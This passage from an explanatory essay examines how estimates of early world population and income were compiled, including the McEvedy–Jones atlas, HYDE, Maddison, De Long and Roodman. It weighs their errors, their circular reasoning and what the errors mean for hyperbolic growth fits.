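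Rounding can also distort growth directly. The atlas lists 900,000 people in Portugal in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. Under the rounding rules, the first figure could stand for anything from 850,000 to 950,000, and the second for 1.125 to 1.375 million. The true increase could therefore be as low as 18% or as high as 62%, a slightly wider range than Guinnane's 19% to 58%.

Rounding is the smallest problem with the atlas's world totals. A total of 170 million, rounded to the nearest 5 million, is off by at most 1.5%. But small errors matter when growth is slow. The atlas gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. If the only error in these figures came from rounding to the nearest quarter of a million, population grew by between 18% and 32% over the 5,000 years, and the annual growth rate could be up to a quarter higher or lower than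 the atlas implies.

Population also appears twice in a hyperbolic fit, as the population's size and as part of its growth rate. If a compiler's figure is too low by accident, the population looks small and its growth over the following period looks fast, which makes growth appear to depend less on size than it did. If the compiler instead adjusted the figure to fit a rising curve, growth will appear to depend more on size than it did. The standard result about classical measurement error covers neither case, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing how the errors arose.

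Guinnane also tested how much a published result could depend on figures that are not separate observations. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian had found that the arrival of the potato raised populations in the Old World after 1700. About three quarters of their African observations came from dividing the atlas's regional totals among modern countries, so every country in a region had the same growth rate. When Guinnane dropped those observations, the estimated effect fell only slightly but was no longer statistically significant. When he dropped the divided regions on every continent, the effect got larger and stayed significant. The result therefore depends more on Africa, where the figures are weakest, than on the division of regions. World totals are not affected by this division, but they include the same African guesses.

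### China and Rome

A world total can only be as good as its largest parts, and in 1 CE these were China, India and the Roman Empire.

The Han census of 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million people, over a third of the atlas's world total for 1 CE and about a quarter of HYDE's. No other ancient figure for so many people is as reliable. But officials registered households to tax them and call up their labour, so they missed people who hid, fled or lived beyond the government's reach. The register of 157 CE lists about 56 million people, and the one of 280 CE lists about 16 million. Wars and epidemics killed many people in between, but part of the fall occurred because the government lost control over people it was trying to count. If the census of 2 CE missed one person in five, China had about 75 million people.

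The French demographic institute INED considers China's medieval data the most consistent of any country's, despite some gaps, but the atlas makes limited use of them. Guinnane cites the economic historian Kent Deng, who argues that the compilers could have built a reasonable series from Chinese sources they didn't use. Guinnane also points out that China's population in the atlas grows by a third in the fifteenth century, exactly like European Russia's.

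Uncertainty about China lasted into the twentieth century. In the early 1920s, one statistical yearbook changed its estimate for Asia by 100 million within three years, because it first accepted the Chinese census of 1910–11 and then rejected it. Two estimates of China's population from the same period differed by 200 million, or about 11% of the world total at the time, while HYDE's margin for 1900 is 5%.

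Totals from Rome's censuses survive in the works of ancient historians and in an inscription by the emperor Augustus, and scraps of local records survive on papyrus from Egypt. The main dispute is about whom Augustus counted. A census in 70 BCE recorded about 900,000 citizens, and his own in 28 BCE recorded just over 4 million. Historians who favour the "low count" think Augustus included women and children, whereas earlier censuses had covered only adult men. Those who favour the "high count" think he still counted only adult men. In that case, if men made up about a third of all citizens, there would have been some 12 million citizens in total, most of them in Italy.

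The argument affects estimates for the whole empire, because a much larger Italian population would make crowded provinces more plausible. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a blog post by an ancient historian, reports that serious estimates of the empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three. It names Walter Scheidel and Geoffrey Kron as prominent figures in the debate. The atlas gives a low estimate of 46 million people at the empire's height. If that is the bottom of a threefold range, the top is 138 million, but the lowest defensible figure may be slightly below 46 million, in which case the top would be lower too.

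### India, Africa and the Americas

India had perhaps as many people as China or Rome, but no ancient count of them survives. Maddison put its population in 1 CE at 75 million, nearly a third of his world total. The atlas's world total of 170 million is too low to fit that figure. Subtracting the 60 million people in the Han census and roughly 46 million in the Roman Empire leaves only 64 million for India and everyone else on earth. The atlas and later series therefore differ for 1 CE largely because of their figures for Asia, even though the atlas's compilers defended their low total with an argument about Rome.

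Detailed early data for sub-Saharan Africa are virtually non-existent, according to INED. The atlas covers two thousand years of African population, but the earliest evidence it cites is from the seventeenth century. Later researchers have produced better-reasoned figures by working back from colonial censuses. According to Guinnane, those censuses are not very reliable, and the growth rates used are guesses based on other parts of the world. Such guesses are especially risky because the slave trade took people from some regions and not others. The atlas puts Africa's population in 1700 at 61 million, a tenth of the world total, but half or twice that number would be hard to rule out.

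The widest dispute is over the Americas. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) lists the ranges that Alexander Koch and colleagues found when they surveyed earlier estimates in 2019:

| Region | Lowest estimate (millions) | Highest estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 2.2 | 52 |
| Yucatán | 2.3 | 13 |
| Amazonia | 1 | 20 |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 | 18 |

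Most of these estimates start from the writings of early travellers or from colonial records. Some travellers took their numbers from other stories instead of counting, and by the time settlers did count people, disease, forced labour and killing had already reduced the population. Archaeology helps in places, but a large village is hard to tell from a small one whose inhabitants rebuilt their houses on new plots whenever the old ones decayed.

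Koch and colleagues saw no way to judge between the studies, so they used all of them and looked for the middle of the distribution. Book and Sword gives two reasons to distrust that method. First, later counts of indigenous people set a rough minimum but nothing sets a maximum, so a middle value will tend to be too high. Second, the low and high figures for Amazonia belong to rival theories. In one, most people hunted and fished, and in the other they farmed large areas, so a number halfway between the figures is probably wrong under either theory.

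The atlas deals with the problem by choosing low estimates. For Mexico, it prefers an estimate of at most 5 million to one of more than 30 million. It argues that the higher figure implies an improbable collapse, and it compares Mexico with other parts of the world "at comparable levels of culture". This comparison uses the circular method again, since it assumes that a given kind of society has a given population density.

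Some ranges have narrowed. Guinnane cites research on the area north of Mexico City, where estimates once ran from 1.2 million to 18 million and later work lowered the upper figure to 6.1 million. Other ranges remain wide. A discussion on the blog Statistical Modeling quotes Livi-Bacci's estimate that Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) had several hundred thousand people when Columbus arrived. Other scholars have proposed 2 to 8 million.

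### How much the regions could move the world total

The next table compares these disputes with the atlas's rounded world totals of 170 million for 1 CE, 425 million for 1500 and 610 million for 1700. The ranges for Rome and the Americas come from actual disputes, while those for China, India and Africa show the effect of an error of plausible size.

| Region | Range (millions) | Assumption | Width of range, as share of world total |
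|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2 CE | 60–75 | Census complete, or missed a fifth | 9% |
| Roman citizens, 28 BCE | 4–12 | Low count or high count | 5% |
| Roman Empire, 1 CE | 46–138 | Atlas's figure at the bottom of a threefold range | 54% |
| India, 1 CE | 37–75 | Half of Maddison's figure, or all of it | 22% |
| Americas, 1492 | 6–103 | Sum of the four regions above | 23% |
| Africa, 1700 | 30–122 | Half or twice the atlas's figure | 15% |

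The empire's population figure already includes the Roman citizens listed in their own row. The dispute over Italy's population alone hardly affects the world total, but the higher estimates for the whole empire could raise that total by half.

How much such errors affect the world total depends on whether they go in the same direction. Suppose the world consisted of five equal regions, each with a typical error of 50%. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 22%. If every region's estimate were too low by half, the total would also be too low by half. The atlas's errors cancel less than unrelated errors would, because its compilers applied to most of the world the same general view of how many people a traditional economy could support. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues think their main historical sources, including the atlas, are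 probably on the low side.

### What the compilers can say in their defence

The atlas's compilers never claimed it was a work of scholarship. They predicted that academics would find it irritating, and they assured readers that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Klein Goldewijk and colleagues likewise warn that their figures for years before 1500 should be used with caution. People who used the figures without reading these warnings are largely to blame. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), an essay by an ancient historian, complains that social scientists rely confidently on the atlas although it is "mostly built on sand".

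A better defence of the population figures is that other evidence limits how wrong they could be. The Han census and the low estimate for Rome together account for more than 100 million people in 1 CE, without counting India, Persia, Africa or the Americas, which rules out the bottom of HYDE's range. Farming sets a looser upper limit. In the 1930s, two archaeologists calculated that Yucatán might have held up to 53 million people, about as many as all of Catholic and Protestant Europe in 1492, but they advised readers not to take the figure too seriously.

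The estimates for 1 CE in the Census Bureau's table run from 170 million to 400 million, a factor of 2.4. Wherever the true figure lies in that range, world population had grown enormously since the end of the Ice Age and was still a small fraction of today's 8.3 billion. The atlas is accurate enough to establish this, but it is much less useful for determining when growth sped up, or by how much.

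The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who used the atlas in 2002, admitted that some of its country figures were contentious but said the estimates were consistent with more recent research. They cited the Census Bureau's comparison, which is not an independent check. They allowed for measurement error in their calculations, and Guinnane credits them with using the atlas about as carefully as anyone can. He does not think historians should give up on estimating early populations. Someone could produce a better figure for Poland in 1400, for example, perhaps just by reading newer books, or perhaps by doing original archaeological work.

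Klein Goldewijk and colleagues defend their series on the ground that its growth rates look plausible. That argument is reasonable for their purpose, which is to map past land use for climate research. It does not justify using the series for a hyperbolic fit, because the growth rates are what the fit is supposed to estimate.

### The latest revisions

Recent work has improved parts of the record without replacing the old estimates of total world population. In June 2025, Klein Goldewijk (2025) released HYDE 3.5, which supersedes version 3.4, in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. According to Copernicus Land Change Lab's *HYDE project*, the new version adds radiocarbon evidence for when farming began in Europe and Asia and updates African population figures for 1850 to 1950. The radiocarbon evidence concerns the map of early farmland, and the African figures are too recent to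 affect ancient growth rates.

Researchers continue to build on HYDE. *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*, an October 2026 paper about the origins of farming, starts from HYDE to make its own population reconstruction. That reconstruction is therefore not independent support for HYDE, and citing it as such would repeat an old mistake.

### Errors in every early figure and errors in one

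An error that scales all the early figures by the same factor doesn't change the growth rates between them. The atlas lists 50 million people in 1000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE, which implies growth of 0.12% a year. If the true populations were twice as large at both dates, the growth rate would be the same.

If the population in 1000 CE was double the atlas's figure, it was 530 million, more than the 425 million the atlas gives for 1500. Either population fell by a fifth over those five centuries, or the figure for 1500 is also too low. If all the early figures are too low, the error must shrink at some point before the modern censuses, and growth looks faster than it was during the period when the error shrinks. For example, world population grows by 44% between 1500 and 1700 in the atlas. If the Americas had 97 million more people in 1500 than the atlas estimates, and nearly all of that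 extra population was gone by 1700, the world grew by only 17%.

An error in a single benchmark year changes the growth rates on either side of it in opposite directions, as the choice between 170 million and 300 million for 1 CE does. There is an even larger disagreement about 5000 BCE. Newberry calls HYDE essentially identical to the atlas apart from its modern figures and some regional additions, but for that date HYDE 3.2 has 19 million people and the atlas has 5 million. The effect on growth is dramatic:

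| Series | 10,000 BCE (millions) | 5000 BCE (millions) | 1 CE (millions) | Growth per year before 5000 BCE | Growth per year after 5000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 4 | 5 | 170 | 0.0045% | 0.071% |
| HYDE 3.2 | 4.4 | 19 | 232 | 0.029% | 0.050% |

In the atlas, population grows sixteen times as fast after 5000 BCE as before it, and in HYDE less than twice as fast. The atlas estimates 5 million people in 5000 BCE, and HYDE estimates 19 million. If HYDE's estimate replaces the atlas's and the atlas's other figures stay the same, growth is about 40% faster after 5000 BCE than before it. HYDE's margin of error for that date is about 85%, which gives a range of 3 million to 35 million people. Both estimates fall within that range, so HYDE can't show which is right.

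## How world output before 1820 was estimated

Early output figures are population figures multiplied by an estimated average income, because nobody recorded average income for most of history. Angus Maddison estimated it country by country for a handful of benchmark years and assumed a minimum where he had no evidence. Brad De Long calculated a world average from the growth rate of population. Roodman used Maddison's figures where they existed and filled the gaps with his own rule.

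### Maddison's benchmark years

Maddison's *The World Economy* gives incomes for 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820 CE, and for more closely spaced years after that. Maddison valued past output in 1990 international dollars, which price a good the same in every country, so a sack of rice counts for as much in China as in France. De Long (1998) explains in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* that the prices come from a country in the middle of the world income distribution, and are scaled so that American income in 1990 equals its ordinary dollar value.

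Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who have continued Maddison's work, sort his estimates into four groups by the quality of their evidence, according to the economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. The best are official statistics. The second group is historians' estimates that roughly follow the official method and use plenty of data, the third is estimates from indirect signs of income, and the last is "guess estimates". Felice places pre-industrial incomes in the third group, where a typical indirect sign is the share of people living in towns.

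Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, traces almost all estimates of Roman income to Raymond Goldsmith, who in 1984 estimated average income in 14 CE at 380 sesterces a year. Maddison kept that average but revised its components and the empire's population. He converted it into dollars by comparing Roman income with the average income of another economy.

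Estimates of Roman income in dollars depend as much on the conversion as on the figure in sesterces. Milanovic and two colleagues priced a bare subsistence basket at 180 sesterces a year, which makes Goldsmith's average of 380 sesterces 2.11 times subsistence. The average Roman therefore lived on $844 a year if subsistence is $400, as Maddison assumed, or $633 if it is $300, another common choice.

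For the centuries after 1500, Maddison relied heavily on assumed growth rates. De Long reports that Maddison assumed incomes grew from 1500 to 1820 by 0.2% a year in Western Europe, by 0.1% a year in Eastern Europe and Latin America, and not at all in Asia and Africa. Maddison attributed the 0.2% rate, which adds up to a 90% rise over 320 years, to the economist Simon Kuznets. In line with the assumption of no growth in Asia, China's income in Maddison's later tables is $600 at every benchmark from 1500 to 1820.

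The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* estimates that income per person did not grow in the first millennium and then rose by about 50% between 1000 and 1820. Growth after 1820 was far faster.

### The $400 floor

The economic historian Gregory Clark (not the Colin Clark who estimated populations) thinks Maddison's assumptions created the slow rise before 1820. In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*, he calls the figures for those years "fictions".

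Maddison assigned an income of about $400 to any society that seemed primitive enough. Of the 27 incomes he lists for countries and regions in 1000 CE, 26 are between $400 and $450. By 1820, when the evidence is better, almost every society outside Africa has an income well above that. His estimates therefore show growth between those dates whether or not incomes actually rose. Clark points out that if Maddison had chosen $700 for subsistence, the estimates would show no growth at all from 1 to 1820 CE. The African incomes near $400 in 1820 don't support the $400 figure, because Maddison had no output data for Africa at that date and assumed those incomes too.

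Clark also argues that $400 a year is too little to live on. A kilogram of white bread cost $1.55 in the United States in 1990, so by his reckoning that would buy about three quarters of a kilogram a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. And $400 is an average, so the poor would have had less. Anthropologists who studied the diets of modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators found a median of 2,340 calories a day, much of it from meat, which costs more than bread. Clark values such a diet at at least twice Maddison's floor.

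Wage data support the same conclusion. If a society has an average income of $400 a year, 70% of it goes to wages, and 40% of people work 300 days a year at the unskilled wage, each worker earns $2.33 a day, enough for about 1.5 kilograms of bread. English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kilograms of bread a day in 1209, the earliest year with evidence, and 9 kilograms in the 1440s.

English wages in the 1440s were unusually high because plague had made labour scarce, so the figure for 1209 is harder to dismiss. Some historians believe that medieval people worked far fewer days than their descendants, but even 150 days a year at the 1209 wage would imply an income more than twice Maddison's floor. Maddison knew about the wage evidence and rejected it as a guide to average income. He had a point, because wages leave out rents, profits and the produce of people who worked for themselves.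 But these omissions make an income estimate too low, and Clark uses wages only to set a minimum.

Clark found similar guesswork in the European figures. In them, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all grow by exactly 0.170% a year from 1500 to 1820. For Britain, Maddison assumed that income grew between 1500 and 1700 at the rate other economists had estimated for 1700 to 1801, which includes part of the industrial revolution. His figure for Italian income is $1,100 in 1500, 1600 and 1700, presumably because the share of Italians living in towns stayed near 14%. But one study suggests that real wages in northern and central Italy fell by nearly half between 1500 and 1800.

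The urban share of a population may be a poor guide to its income. In England it rose from 3.5% in 1550 to 20.3% in 1800 without any gain in real wages. Men's wills, which often state an occupation, put the share of people working in farming and similar occupations at only 60% in 1570. The low urban share in 1550 would suggest 70 to 80%, but most craftsmen and traders lived in the countryside.

In Roodman's output series, the world economy grows 9.5-fold between 1 and 1820 CE. Population accounts for a factor of 6.2 and income per person for a factor of 1.5. If Clark were right and income had been flat, output would have grown by about 0.10% a year instead of 0.12%. That difference matters, but disputes about population can produce larger ones.

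### De Long's method: income from population growth

De Long wanted a series that reached back to 1 million BCE, long before any wage or tax records. He started with Kremer's population figures, but noted that another source would have worked as well because nearly all the published series are close together. He added that this agreement "does not mean that the estimates are correct".

He then compared Maddison's world incomes with world population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. When population growth was one percentage point a year faster, average income was $1,165 higher, and this relationship accounted for 84% of the variation in income. De Long gave it a Malthusian reading, in which people with more than they need to survive raise more children, so population grows faster the further income is above subsistence. On that reading, one can calculate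 an ancient population's average income from its growth rate.

Roodman found weaknesses in the modern data behind De Long's calculation. Several of the data points, including those for 1800, 1850, 1875 and 1940, are themselves imputed. De Long also measured population growth over inconsistent periods, pairing income in 1800 with growth over the next 50 years but income in 1960 with growth over the next five.

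Before projecting the relationship backwards, De Long smoothed the ancient growth rates. For each date he took the growth rate over the interval before it and the two intervals after it, and averaged the three without regard to their length. His published incomes then match a short formula, before any allowance for new goods:

income = $340 + $1,165 × smoothed population growth in % a year

The $340 is his income for 1 million BCE, when population hardly grew. The formula reproduces his figures for the three dates that overlap with Maddison's:

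| Year | Growth in the three intervals (% a year) | Average | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.063, 0.045, 0.057 | 0.055 | $340 + $64 = $404 |
| 1000 | 0.091, 0.189, 0.118 | 0.132 | $340 + $154 = $494 |
| 1500 | 0.194, 0.249, 0 | 0.148 | $340 + $172 = $512 |

The middle growth rate for 1 CE comes from the 13 years between 1 and 14 CE, when Kremer's population estimate rises from 170 million to 171 million. This rate gets the same weight as the rate for the previous 200 years. Raising the 14 CE figure by one million, which is far less than the margin of error in any ancient population estimate, would change average world income in 1 CE from $404 to $420.

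The method gives stranger results for earlier dates. De Long's estimate of income in 800 BCE is $530, higher than his estimate for 1600 CE. It is higher only because Kremer's population estimates grow quickly between 1000 and 500 BCE, and that growth comes from McEvedy and Jones's rough account of how fast population doubled.

Roodman objects mainly to the projection itself. In the nineteenth century the world was escaping the Malthusian pattern, and income and population rose together partly because of industry, medicine and trade. There is little reason to expect the $1,165 figure to apply to Bronze Age farmers.

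De Long later gave a fuller defence in new passages added to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint. He wrote cheerfully that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, roughly doubled their numbers every generation, growing about 2.5% a year. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so De Long concluded that most people must have been living barely above subsistence. He cited skeletons as confirmation, since pre-industrial men averaged about 63 inches (160 cm) in height, compared with 69 inches today.

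Sean Manning, the ancient historian who writes Book and Sword, disputes both parts of the argument. Foraging and early farming societies had many ways of limiting births, so a population could grow slowly without being hungry. Studies of skeletons from pre-modern Europe and the Mediterranean usually put men at 165 to 170 centimetres. Clark reports similar heights, with a median of 166 centimetres for societies in 1000 CE and earlier, only 2 centimetres below English men around 1820. If height is a fair guide to income, De Long underestimated ancient incomes because he underestimated ancient heights.

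### An extra fourfold growth for new goods

De Long's last step allows for things that nobody could buy in the past. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard measures greatly understate growth because they ignore new and better products. De Long estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some theories of growth, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. If the old kinds make up only a quarter of today's range, the range has quadrupled, so De Long multiplied growth since 1800 by four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and offered three income series, in 1990 international dollars:

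| Series | 10,000 BCE | 1 CE | 1000 | 1500 | 1800 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Long's preferred series | 93 | 109 | 133 | 138 | 195 | 6,539 |
| Without the new-goods adjustment | 344 | 404 | 494 | 512 | 722 | 6,103 |
| Constant before 1500 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 210 | 6,539 |

De Long set all three series to match actual income in 1990, so the extra growth lowers every earlier figure. His figure of $109 for 1 CE is a quarter of the one in the second series because he discounts income for how few kinds of things people could buy, not because he assumes they had less bread. The third series also includes this adjustment, but follows Maddison's assumptions after 1500 and holds income at subsistence before that.

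The adjustment raises annual output growth between 1800 and 2000 from about 2.0% to 2.7% and leaves growth before 1800 unchanged. A curve fitted to the preferred series therefore bends more sharply. Roodman objects that the range and quality of goods also improved before 1800, for example in many places between 800 and 1800. He could not quantify those gains, so he left out all adjustments of this kind.

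Newberry also prefers the series without the adjustment. De Long had written that he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his present income but could not buy anything invented since 1800. Newberry replies that a fair comparison would also replace De Long's memories with those of someone who had grown up around 1800, who would not miss goods that had not been invented.

### Did income rise or fall in the first millennium?

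Maddison had not yet published world incomes for years before 1820 when he supplied the data for De Long's calculation, so his later figures offered a check on it:

| | 1 CE | 1000 | 1500 | Change, 1 to 1000 | Change, 1000 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 | −3% | +25% |
| De Long, without new goods | $404 | $494 | $512 | +22% | +4% |

Maddison has income slipping in the first millennium and growing over the next five centuries, whereas De Long puts nearly all the growth in the first millennium. Roodman counts this as a failure of De Long's method, but the failure is serious only if Maddison's figures are right. If Clark is correct about the $400 floor, Maddison's figures are no better a standard than De Long's. Their estimates for 1 CE differ by only 16%, which is small compared with the disputes about population. But both economists expected early incomes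 to be near subsistence, so their agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate.

The choice of income series matters more for growth rates, which the fits use. With De Long's incomes and Kremer's population, world output grows by 0.065% a year in the first millennium and 0.10% a year from 1000 to 1500, about 1.6 times as fast. In Roodman's series, which uses Maddison's incomes with some revisions, growth is almost four times as fast in the second period as in the first. Even so, switching to De Long's series moves Roodman's median explosion date by only nine years.

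### Roodman's composite series

For 1 CE, Roodman uses a population of 168 million, slightly below the atlas's rounded 170 million, and Maddison's income of $467 per person. Multiplying population by income gives an output of $78 billion.

Roodman's output series combines Maddison's incomes per person with the atlas's populations, but the two sources differ on the ancient world. Maddison's own estimate of world population in 1 CE was over a third higher than the atlas's, and he estimated that it grew by only a sixth in the first millennium. Since income per person did not rise in his estimates, output also grew by about a sixth. The atlas's population grows much faster over the same period, so Roodman gets output growth of 53%, a growth rate roughly three times Maddison's.

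Roodman changes sources again at 1500, using Maddison's population figures from that date. He also raises Maddison's estimate of income per person in 1500 from $566 to $625 to reflect newer research on Western Europe. Output in 1500 is therefore 14% higher than the atlas's population figure and Maddison's original income estimate would give, so some of the growth the series shows just before 1500 comes from the change of sources.

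For dates between Maddison's, Roodman assumes that income moves in step with population on a logarithmic scale. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, population rises from 4 million to 168 million and income from $400 to $467. By 5000 BCE population has reached 5 million, 6% of the way on that scale, so income also rises 6% of the way, to $404.

The rule joins whatever endpoints it has, so its meaning changes from one period to the next:

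| Period | Population (millions) | Income | Change in income when population rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 168 | $400 to $467 | +0.4% |
| 1 to 1000 | 168 to 265 | $467 to $453 | −0.6% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 438 | $453 to $625 | +6.3% |

In these estimates, a larger population makes the world slightly richer before 1 CE, slightly poorer for the next thousand years, and much richer after that. This pattern follows only from three pairs of endpoints, and no theory of growth predicts it.

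The rule used to estimate output makes it grow about 1.04 times as fast as population in every interval between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The eight output figures before the Common Era are therefore population estimates with a nearly constant multiplier, rather than evidence about the economy. If an output fit and a population fit agree about those millennia, the agreement doesn't confirm either fit.

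Roodman defends the rule on the grounds that population and income have risen together in the long run, but he acknowledges that it can be wrong over shorter periods, such as during the Black Death. World population in his series falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so the rule lowers average income from $551 to $541. Historians generally think that European incomes rose after the plague, because the survivors had more land each and could demand higher wages.

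Roodman's own table has evidence of this in a separate series for France, which draws on wages and prices in sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. In that series, French income rises by 26% between 1300 and 1400. France was a small part of the world, and the plague may have raised incomes less elsewhere, so world income could still have fallen. But the interpolated decline of $10 comes only from the fall in population, so it isn't evidence that world income fell.

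De Long's method does produce a rise in income after the plague, from $331 in 1300 to $476 in 1400, but partly by accident. He smoothed growth over the two following intervals, so the income for 1400 depends on how fast population grew in the sixteenth century.

### What the Maddison Project has revised

A group of Maddison's colleagues founded the Maddison Project in March 2010, a month before he died, to keep his estimates up to date. In *The Maddison Project*, Bolt and van Zanden (2014) reported that most of the new research concerned the years before 1820. This research led them to reassess incomes in early modern Western Europe and broadly confirmed Maddison's income levels for Asia. Roodman's higher figure for 1500 comes from this revision. The research replaced some of Maddison's assumptions with evidence, but mostly for Western Europe, which already had the best records.

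The latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It added income estimates for 13 countries that go back to centuries before the industrial revolution. In its announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024), the centre concludes that there were pockets of growth before 1820 but the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. This differs from the slow but steady climb in Maddison's tables, though 13 countries are too few to settle the question for the world.

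The project has also changed its unit from 1990 dollars to 2011 dollars, which affects how countries' incomes compare. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare the effects of using 1990 prices, 2011 prices or several sets of prices on income estimates before 1940. In 2011 dollars, the release puts income per person in 1 CE at $1,407 in Roman Italy, $1,275 in Greece and $1,116 in Egypt, as Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* reports. Maddison's $400 subsistence floor is about $658 in the same unit, so the three incomes are between 1.7 and 2.1 times subsistence.

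Researchers still have to rely on Maddison's own estimates for a world total before 1820. The Maddison Project's 2014 revisions did not include world totals. When Newberry added up the regions in the 2020 release, he got a sharp rise around 1250 followed by a slow decline until about 1700, probably because the regions do not cover the whole world and their coverage changes over time. He saw no robust way to fix this, so he used De Long's series instead. The 2023 release has data for some countries and regions from 1 CE, but the newest world series, Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* (updated in July 2026), still combines it with Maddison's 2010 database, which contains estimates he made before his death.

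### Were ancient incomes really flat?

Clark and De Long both think living standards hardly improved before the nineteenth century, though they disagree about how low those standards were. Manning disputes that they stayed flat. He contrasts a person in 10,000 BCE, who lived among a few dozen relatives and owned a handful of locally made things, with one in Italy under Augustus, who might live in a brick building in a town of thousands and own several boxes of goods, some from hundreds of miles away. The Italian may have eaten worse and been ill more often. Still, Roodman's series assigns $400 to the forager and $467 to the average person of Augustus's time, and so small a difference may mean that the series uses the wrong measure.

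Ancient GDP is hard to estimate partly because GDP counts goods at their prices, and people in the ancient world sold only a tiny fraction of what they made. Modern statisticians struggle with this too, and a change of method raised Nigeria's official GDP by 89% in a single year. Manning also considers the ancient estimates circular, since historians of the ancient world adjust their models to what economists call reasonable, and economists then cite those historians in support.

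Specialists disagree about Roman economic growth. The historian Keith Hopkins, in an essay in Heller's *Keith Hopkins, Economic Growth of the Roman Empire*, argued that Roman rule made modest growth possible, tiny by modern standards but significant for some Romans. Lo Cascio and Malanima, in *Ancient and Pre-Modern Economies*, find that incomes in the ancient Mediterranean rose and fell within a narrow range, with no lasting rise from antiquity to the eve of industrialisation. The two views are compatible if the Roman gains were later lost.

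Manning thinks cycles were the normal pattern. *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’* quotes him on places with good price and population records, such as medieval England and Babylonia under the Persians. Wages there tended to fall when population rose and rise when it fell, and an ordinary worker might consume twice as much in the best times as in the worst. The French series in Roodman's table fits this description. Income was $1,853 in 1400, in 2011 dollars, then lower for three centuries, and only $1,867 in 1820. De Long has since accepted part of the point and cites research showing that incomes in most European countries changed noticeably from year to year between 1300 and 1800.

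Cycles of that size would be large compared with anything in the early output series. A doubling of income over a century would add 0.7% a year to output growth, while the atlas's estimates imply that world population grew by 0.12% a year in the last millennium BCE. Booms in one region would partly cancel slumps in another, so world income must have varied less than income in any one country. But Roodman's series has no independent income figure between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and only one between 1 and 1500. His model estimates how strongly random shocks affect growth, but for those periods the data omit any swings in income that were not matched by swings in population.

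## What radiocarbon dates and genetics say about early population growth

The published population series agree partly because their compilers copied one another, so checking them requires independent evidence. Archaeologists have radiocarbon-dated many thousands of pieces of charcoal, bone and seed that people left behind, and geneticists can look for traces of past growth in the DNA of living people. These methods can give rough growth rates, though not head counts, and growth rates are the most important early data for a hyperbolic fit.

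### How dates become a population curve

Living things take in carbon, a tiny share of which is radioactive and decays at a known rate once they die. A laboratory can measure how much radioactive carbon remains in a piece of charcoal and so estimate when the wood stopped growing. In 1987 the archaeologist John Rick proposed that the number of radiocarbon dates from a period could indicate the population at the time, since more people light more fires and throw away more bones.

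Crema and Bevan (2020), in *Inference from Large Sets of Radiocarbon Dates*, describe how researchers now build the curve. The amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere has varied, so they first calibrate each measurement, which means converting it into a probability for every calendar year. They then add up the probabilities from all the samples, year by year. Three invented samples show the procedure, here by century:

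| Sample | 3200–3100 BCE | 3100–3000 BCE | 3000–2900 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Seed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is the summed radiocarbon curve. The value 1.2 suggests only that slightly more of the dated material comes from the middle century than from the other two. The curve has no units, so 1.2 does not represent a number of people.

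Most studies then make two adjustments. Some sites, such as Grimes Graves, a prehistoric flint mine in eastern England, have far more dates than their size would justify. Researchers therefore group dates from the same site that are close together in time and count each group once. They also correct for the greater loss of older remains, which have had longer to rot or wash away.

### One growth rate for foragers and farmers

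Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They collected 7,986 dates, excluded 86 with measurement errors of more than 300 years, and fitted an exponential curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago. The population grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years.

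Published studies had found similar growth rates elsewhere: 0.05% for North America as a whole, and close to 0.04% for Australia and for Europe during its transition to farming. Over the long run, European farming populations had therefore grown no faster than American foraging populations. Zahid and colleagues concluded that the rate of growth depended on something common to all humans, perhaps the global climate or biology, rather than on how people got their food.

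This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind hyperbolic growth, in which growth speeds up as population and technology advance. At 0.041% a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. That increase should raise the growth rate almost fivefold with Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55, and 18-fold with Kremer's value of 1. An exponential curve would fit such accelerating growth badly. However, the theory concerns all the people who can share ideas, and the foragers of two American states were at most a small part of such a group.

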